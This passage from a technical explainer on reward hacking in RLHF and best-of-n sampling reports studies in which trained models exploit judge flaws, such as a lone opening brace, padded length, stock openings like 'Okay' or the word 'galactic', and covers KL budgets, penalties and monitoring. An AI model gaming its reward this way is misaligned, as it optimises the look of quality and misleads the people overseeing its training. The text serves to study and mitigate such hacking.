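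Including m explains why exploitation occurred only on hard problems. Early in training, the exploitable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems and 61% to 67% of responses to easy ones. A pattern that the judge accepts 60% of the time is therefore a big improvement on a typical answer to a hard problem, but no improvement on a typical answer to an easy one. Of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problem set, seven showed exploitation on the hard set alone and none showed it on the easy set alone.

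It is harder to establish whether training follows the lowest KL cost. For a small gain in reward, the KL cost of using a pattern is inversely proportional to p(f − m)², so it gives the judge's errors more weight than exposure does. In six extra runs, Lyu and colleagues inserted only two patterns, one with a higher propensity and the other with a higher false-positive rate. In all six, the pattern that exposure predicted was exploited first, but that pattern also had the lower KL cost. The 12 main runs don't separate the two measures either. Any weighting in which the logarithm of propensity counts between 0.46 and 1.66 times as much as the logarithm of the false-positive rate predicts the winners correctly, and the KL cost, ignoring m, corresponds to a weighting of 0.5.

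The results rule out a simpler forecast that ranks patterns by ln(1/p), the KL divergence needed to make a pattern universal. This forecast depends on propensity alone and was right in only two runs. A developer also needs to know how much the judge rewards each pattern to predict which ones a model will exploit.

Exposure also predicted when exploitation began. The starting step was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, and in the six extra runs it always fell within the range that Lyu and colleagues had recorded beforehand. They also repeated four main runs with a rule that rejected one pattern, and exposure predicted the first exploit in three of them. In the fourth, the judge accepted 30% of responses with the predicted pattern and 26% of all responses, so the pattern had almost no advantage and never became more common.

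In six runs, a second pattern later increased sharply, and in every case the judge accepted it more often than the first. This is consistent with the tilt, which increasingly favours the pattern with the higher average reward as λ grows, whatever the two patterns' starting rates. An audit of the starting model therefore indicates which pattern the model will exploit first, but not necessarily which it will exploit by the end of training.

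### Why rare behaviours stay rare

The doses in the main runs also show how exploitation depends on a pattern's starting rate. The KL calculations below assume that the model produced each pattern as often as it appeared in the fine-tuning data, which was approximately true.

| Share of fine-tuning data | Nats to make the pattern universal | Patterns exploited |
|---|---|---|
| None | more than 9 | 0 of 42 |
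| 0.3% | 5.8 | 0 of 112 |
| 1.2% | 4.4 | 2 of 112 |
| 4.0% | 3.2 | 7 of 112 |

Patterns with a lower KL cost were exploited more often, although the trend narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). A low starting rate raises a pattern's KL cost, but it also gives training fewer samples from which to learn the pattern. These two effects change together in this table, so it can't show which one kept the judge from being exploited.

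A control run separates the effect of KL cost from the effect of having few examples. Lyu and colleagues trained a model without inserted patterns for 300 steps against a judge that other runs had exploited. Only 5 of its 76,800 responses showed any of the 14 patterns, and the model never learned to exploit one. At that rate, making every response show one of the patterns takes ln(76,800/5), or about 9.6 nats, the same KL as best-of-40,000 sampling. But the run had no KL penalty, so the KL cost can't have prevented exploitation. The model had too few examples to learn from. In the main runs, the first pattern to take off had already earned between 234 and 804 rewards, while the patterns in the control run could have earned at most five.

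If training did find such a pattern, an ordinary KL penalty would offer little protection. If a behaviour adds b points to the score, the tilt multiplies its odds by exp(λb), so a rate of 5 in 76,800 grows to 50% once λb reaches 9.6. With the penalty weight of 0.04 that Singhal and colleagues used, λ is 25, and an advantage of 0.39 points is enough to reach 50%. For an advantage of one point, the weight would have to exceed 0.10 to keep the behaviour below half of all responses.

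Running for more steps, or sampling more responses at each step, makes training more likely to find a rare behaviour without changing its KL cost. A short pilot run that shows no exploitation is therefore poor evidence that a longer run with the same KL limit will be safe. A tighter KL limit restricts how common the behaviour can become, but it doesn't affect how often the reference policy produces it. Fine-tuning the reference policy on data that contains the behaviour makes it both easier to find and lower in KL cost. If fine-tuning raises the behaviour's rate to 1%, the KL cost falls from 9.6 nats to 4.6, and a step with 256 responses contains two or three examples on average, up from about one example every 60 steps.

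Either effect could explain why the model that Wang and colleagues trained never exploited blessing phrases in instruction following or the rigid format in health questions. They think the model might have found both with much longer training, which would mean the cause was too few samples. They don't report the starting rates or the KL, so the explanation remains untested.

Even a known starting rate doesn't determine when exploitation will begin. *SimHack* (2026) reports that the same starting policy can begin exploiting its reward at very different times depending on the training recipe, including the choice and order of prompts, the learning rate and the number of samples. It also finds that a policy that exploits little at first may discover an exploit during training and amplify it quickly. A forecast therefore has to use the prompts, judge and sampling settings of the planned run,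 and a developer who changes any of them needs to measure again.

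## Setting the budget and making style more expensive

A developer can reduce the effect of a judge's biases by limiting K, or by changing the score so that style adds less to it. Limiting K is simpler, but it limits gains in quality as well as style. The number of preference comparisons gives only a rough ceiling on K, so choosing a limit also requires measuring the policy itself.

### Limiting the total

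With best-of-n, the developer limits K by choosing n. They know roughly what K will be before drawing any samples and can change n at any time, because the model's weights stay the same. But every answer takes n samples for as long as the model is in use. Reinforcement learning moves this extra computation into training, but the developer then has to control K by stopping early or adding a KL penalty.

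Early stopping is easier to tune than a penalty weight, because the developer can save checkpoints from one run and choose among a range of budgets afterwards. The developer has to choose a penalty weight before training. With normal scores, ideal training at penalty weight 1/λ stops at K = λ²V/2, so the weight that gives a budget of K is √(V/(2K)). If V is 1, a weight of 0.5 gives 2 nats, and a weight of 0.02 gives 1,250. Real training runs end long before 1,250 nats, and real scores stop rising long before then too. A weight that small slows the policy down, but the number of training steps determines the final K.

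The effect of a penalty weight also depends on the scale of the rewards. Lamparth and colleagues point out that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing the penalty weight by that constant. Doubling a judge's scores leaves its rankings unchanged, but in the normal case it quadruples the K of the ideal policy.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked like early stopping. In their runs, which used a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each, the penalty raised the proxy reward at a given K but didn't improve the gold score. One would expect the higher proxy reward if the penalty moved the policies closer to the exponential tilt.

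They mostly used PPO's defaults and caution that other settings could change this result. PPO also discourages each update from moving far from the policy's recent version, which slows the growth of K. This seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, and they don't know why. Singhal and colleagues did get a better result with a penalty in one of their length-only runs, but they didn't compare it with the unpenalised run at the same K, so stopping the unpenalised run early might have worked just as well.

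Some developers use no KL penalty. In *DAPO* (2025), researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve maths problems using long chains of thought. They dropped the KL term because such a model can end up far from its starting point, so they considered the restriction unnecessary. Their techniques raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 30% to 50%, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the KL term.

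The reward they used is a better reason for dropping the KL penalty. It was 1 for an answer equivalent to the correct one and −1 for any other, so style could not raise the score as long as the check was sound. They still penalized answers longer than about 16,000 tokens. Dropping the KL penalty is riskier when an AI judge compares answers with a reference solution. Lyu and colleagues found that such judges sometimes accept a lone opening brace, and without a KL penalty, nothing limits how common that exploit can become.

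### Tuning the stopping point

A developer with some trusted scores can estimate the best n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* defines the hacking threshold as the setting beyond which true reward falls while K and the proxy reward keep rising. For best-of-n, this is the n at the peak budget. The paper calls its main theorem the "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but the theorem also allows true reward to rise throughout.

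The paper's tuning method, HedgeTune, needs a set of responses with both a proxy score and a trusted one, which could come from a stronger AI judge or an expensive reward model. It converts proxy scores to ranks u and solves for the n at which the average true reward stops changing:

∫ Q(u) · (1 + n·ln u) · u^(n−1) du = 0

As before, Q(u) is the average true reward at rank u. One can get the same answer by trying different values of n and, for each, averaging the trusted scores with each response weighted by n·u^(n−1).

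Suppose a grader ranks most responses perfectly, so that true reward equals u, but the top 5% of its ranks go to worthless responses with a true reward of zero:

| n | K (nats) | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.39 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.04 |

The best choice is n = 4. Estimates for large n depend on the few top-ranked responses, so they need many more trusted scores. By the usual formula for weighted samples, 1,000 trusted scores are equivalent to about 440 independent ones at n = 4 and only about 31 at n = 64.

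The paper also tested tuning on real reward models, using 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts and a larger reward model as the gold standard. Tuning found the peak when the gold score rose and then fell, but the best setting was no selection when the proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout.

Soft best-of-n offers a second setting to tune. It draws n responses, then picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(λr), so a higher score makes a response more likely to win but doesn't guarantee it. At λ = 0 this returns the reference policy, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. If scores lie between 0 and R, *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* proves that

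K ≤ ln[ n / (1 + (n−1)·exp(−λR)) ]

As n increases, this limit approaches λR. If scores range from 0 to 1 and λ = 2, K therefore can't exceed 2 nats, however many responses the developer draws. The limit is loose, since K would be only about 0.15 nats if the scores were uniformly distributed.

For large n, the hacking threshold is the value of λ at which the covariance between proxy and true reward among the selected responses reaches zero. This is the covariance rule applied to the optimised policy instead of the reference policy.

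The argument for an intermediate λ is that stronger selection exposes the policy to the grader's worst errors. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, the upper limit on the loss depends on the grader's mean squared error when λ is near zero and on its largest squared error on any response when λ is very large. Comparing upper limits doesn't prove that smoothing helps in a particular case. In an experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model and two reward models, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n with the weaker reward model, and smoothing reduced the decline.

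Smoothing mainly helps when n is too large. For the grader in the table, soft best-of-64 applied to the ranks reaches an average true reward of 0.59 at the best λ, compared with 0.04 for ordinary best-of-64. But ordinary best-of-4 reaches 0.62 with a sixteenth of the samples.

### Penalising unusual responses

As the heavy-tailed example showed, a KL limit does little to stop a policy from making a few responses enormously more likely. The chi-squared divergence is stricter because it averages the probability ratio itself over the new policy's responses, then subtracts one, whereas KL averages the ratio's logarithm.

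| Change in a group's share of responses | K (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 75% | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 1% to 2% | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| 1% to 50% | 1.61 | 24 |
| One in a million to 1% | 0.08 | 100 |

For small changes, chi-squared is roughly twice K, so it makes little difference which one the developer limits. In the last row, K is less than half its value for best-of-2, but any reasonable chi-squared limit would rule the change out.

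Chi-squared also gives a guarantee about true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, suppose that the developer knows only the correlation κ between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy. Let G be the gain in proxy reward, in standard deviations. They prove that, in units of its own standard deviation,

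gain in true reward ≥ κG − √(1−κ²) · √(χ² − G²)

The first term is the part of true reward that follows the proxy. The second covers the rest, assuming that all the policy's movement that doesn't raise the proxy lowers true reward as much as possible. The policy must produce only responses that the reference policy could also produce.

For the exponential tilt with normal proxy scores, G is √(2K) and χ² is exp(2K) − 1, so we can turn the guarantee into a KL budget:

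| Correlation κ | K with the highest guaranteed gain | Guaranteed gain there | K at which the guarantee runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 1.37 |

These budgets are small because they are set for the worst possible true reward with that correlation. If proxy and true reward are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9, the gain at 0.51 nats is 0.91 standard deviations instead of 0.53, and it keeps rising as KL increases. A developer can't determine which case applies from the correlation alone.

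Liu and colleagues train policies to maximise this lower limit. In five test environments, the policies had better worst-case rewards than those from an earlier method that penalises the square root of chi-squared.

A chi-squared limit can also rule out harmless changes. KL divergence adds across independent features, but 1 + χ² multiplies. In the earlier example where every answer comes to open with "Certainly", K rises by 3.0 nats while 1 + χ² becomes twenty times as large, so this one meaningless habit could use up the whole chi-squared budget.

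Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, object to limits on the whole distribution because they penalise all unusual responses equally, whether or not the reward model misjudges them. Their alternative for best-of-n, which they call caution, lowers the scores of individual responses. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on the reference policy's ordinary responses. The network predicts badly on unusual responses, and they subtract a multiple of its error from the score.

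They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, training the network only on prompts from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The table gives accuracy at best-of-512:

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 (harder maths) | BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model and caution | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Caution alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

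Caution helped on all three sets, but on the two it wasn't trained for, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most predictable answer worked best. Much of caution's benefit on those two sets came from reducing the influence of a very poor reward model, so it should help less with a better one.

Best-of-512 has a KL budget of about 5.2 nats with or without caution, but caution makes it less likely to select answers with rare features. Caution probably offers little protection against a bias toward ordinary long answers, which the network has learned to predict.

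### Changing the judge's weight on a feature

For a common feature such as length, it is more direct to change how much the feature adds to the score. Lengthening answers still takes the same KL, but the KL needed to gain a point through length is inversely proportional to the square of length's weight in the score. In the tablecloth example, the judge adds 0.2 points per hundred words. Subtracting 0.15 points per hundred words leaves a weight of 0.05, so a given gain through length takes 16 times as much KL. On the prompts where quality varied by only 0.1 points, length's share of the budget falls from 90% to 36%.

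The simplest correction is a fixed penalty per word. Lamparth and colleagues note that adding a length term to direct preference optimisation is equivalent when training reaches its ideal policy. A fixed penalty assumes that the bias grows linearly with length. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) fitted a flexible curve instead in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*. They found that reward rose steeply with length for short responses, flattened for longer ones, and sometimes fell slightly for the longest. A per-word penalty set for short responses would therefore be too large for long ones.

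They then retrained the reward model so that its scores no longer followed the curve. Its accuracy rose on pairs where people preferred the shorter answer and fell on pairs where they preferred the longer one, and overall accuracy fell slightly. They see this as the model losing a shortcut, since always choosing the longer answer would be right on 58% of the test pairs. The retraining may also have removed some real information, because longer answers are sometimes better.

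A correction fitted to all prompts together can appear to work and still fail. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published method that fits reward against length across a whole dataset and subtracts the fitted curve. Averaged over five reward models on general instructions, the size of the pooled correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, the only ones best-of-n compares, the size of the correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116. One model's within-prompt correlation went from +0.09 to −0.23, so the correction turned a mild bias toward long responses into a stronger bias toward short ones.

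A second method worked better. It finds the direction in the reward model's internal representation that separates long from short responses to the same prompt, and removes it. On general instructions, it moved the within-prompt correlation toward zero for all five reward models, and the answers chosen by best-of-64 improved for four of them.

### Side effects of a length penalty

A length penalty can change length as intended and still make answers worse in other ways. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO against an 8-billion-parameter reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per hundred tokens. They ran each setting four times, then tested the models on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, asking them to answer each question and state the probability that their answer was right.

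| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

With the heaviest penalty, the model was right 41% of the time, but its stated confidence was 84%. Training without a penalty changed neither figure much, so the penalty caused the damage. The size of the damage is uncertain because the 95% interval for accuracy runs from 29% to 52%, and the experiment covers only one policy, one reward model and one training set.

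The covariance rule offers an explanation. With normal features and a fixed tilt strength, subtracting c points per unit of length changes the average of any other feature f by

−λ · c · Cov(length, f)

If shorter answers to the same prompt tend to be more confident and less accurate, a length penalty raises confidence and lowers accuracy, even if the judge gives confidence no weight. If the judge does reward confidence and the developer holds K fixed instead of λ, confidence can increase further because the KL no longer used on length goes to other rewarded features.

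Lamparth and colleagues suggest that hedging is the link, because qualifications add words and reward models tend to score hedged answers lower. They didn't measure these covariances in their run, so this is still a hypothesis.

The table also suggests that the heavier penalty was too large. Training without a penalty added 12 tokens, and the lighter penalty brought length slightly below its starting point. The heavier penalty brought length 22 tokens below, so that penalty was rewarding the policy for being brief. With the lighter penalty, the loss of accuracy was small enough to be due to chance.

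Lamparth and colleagues recommend applying a correction at several fractions of its full strength and measuring true reward at each. If a partial correction gives a higher true reward than none, the full correction was too strong and the developer can scale it down. If no fraction helps, length was probably a real indicator of quality.

Benchmark scores for the reward model can't replace this test. Lamparth and colleagues construct four reference policies for which a corrected reward model gets the same scores on any fixed benchmark, even one that includes the true reward. Under optimisation, the correction raises true reward for two of the policies and lowers it for the other two. None of the 30 published correction methods they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out a shift to another bias.

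### Biases that appear during training

A developer who corrects every known bias may still find new ones. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for clinical counselling and for creative writing. When they used the reward model alone, reward scores kept rising in both tasks while performance on outside benchmarks peaked and then fell. The share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost zero to about 60%. By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

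Their remedy adds penalties during the run. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and can propose one new penalty for a pattern that the reward model seems to reward. A smaller model checks every response against the current list, and each match lowers the response's score by half a point. On the counselling benchmark, the final score was 3.80 with these penalties and 3.37 without. The model that proposed the penalties also graded this benchmark, but the score was also higher with the penalties when two other models did the grading.

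The method can act only on a pattern that has already appeared, so the "Okay" opening spread as fast with the method as without it until a penalty covered that opening.

They also tried fixing the reward model itself. They built about 15,000 new comparisons in which the preferred reply showed none of the discovered patterns and the other showed at least one, and added them to the original 30,000. The retrained model's accuracy on test data was 78.6%, compared with 78.5% for the old one. Training against it produced the same rise and fall on the counselling benchmark, and most of the patterns discovered in the new run were different. This is a single run on one task, but the share formula would predict this result if the retrained model still had other biases, because some of the KL no longer used on the old biases would go to the remaining ones.

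### What to log

These measurements, taken at every checkpoint on a fixed set of prompts, cover the failures described above:

1. K per response, with average length beside it. If K rises while the proxy reward stays flat, the policy is changing in ways the judge ignores.
2. The proxy reward's average and its within-prompt spread. The spread should also be measured before and after any correction to the judge, because a change in scale acts like a change in the penalty weight.
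3. A trusted score that nobody is optimising, from people, checkable answers or an independent judge. Its within-prompt covariance with the proxy on current responses shows whether more optimisation is likely to help. Near zero, the policy is close to its peak.
4. The averages of several features, including ones that no correction targets. Lamparth and colleagues suggest at least length, confidence and sycophancy. The most common openings and phrases belong here too, since a word like "galactic" won't be on anyone's list in advance.

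To see whether style is taking over, multiply the change in each feature by the judge's weight on it, estimated within prompts among responses with similar trusted scores. Then compare the result with the rise in proxy reward since the last checkpoint. Here is an invented log for a judge that adds 0.2 points per hundred words:

| K (nats) | Gain in proxy reward | Extra words | Points through length | Gain in trusted score |
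|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 50 | 0.10 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 110 | 0.22 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 290 | 0.58 | 1.1 |

Length supplied 30% of the gain between 1 and 2 nats and 72% of the gain between 2 and 4, so the marginal crossover lies somewhere between the last two checkpoints. This isn't visible in the totals, because length still accounts for less than a third of the whole gain at 4 nats. The trusted score has also stopped rising, so the developer should go back to the checkpoint at 2 nats. If it were still rising, the crossover alone would be a reason to correct the judge's weight on length, but not to stop.
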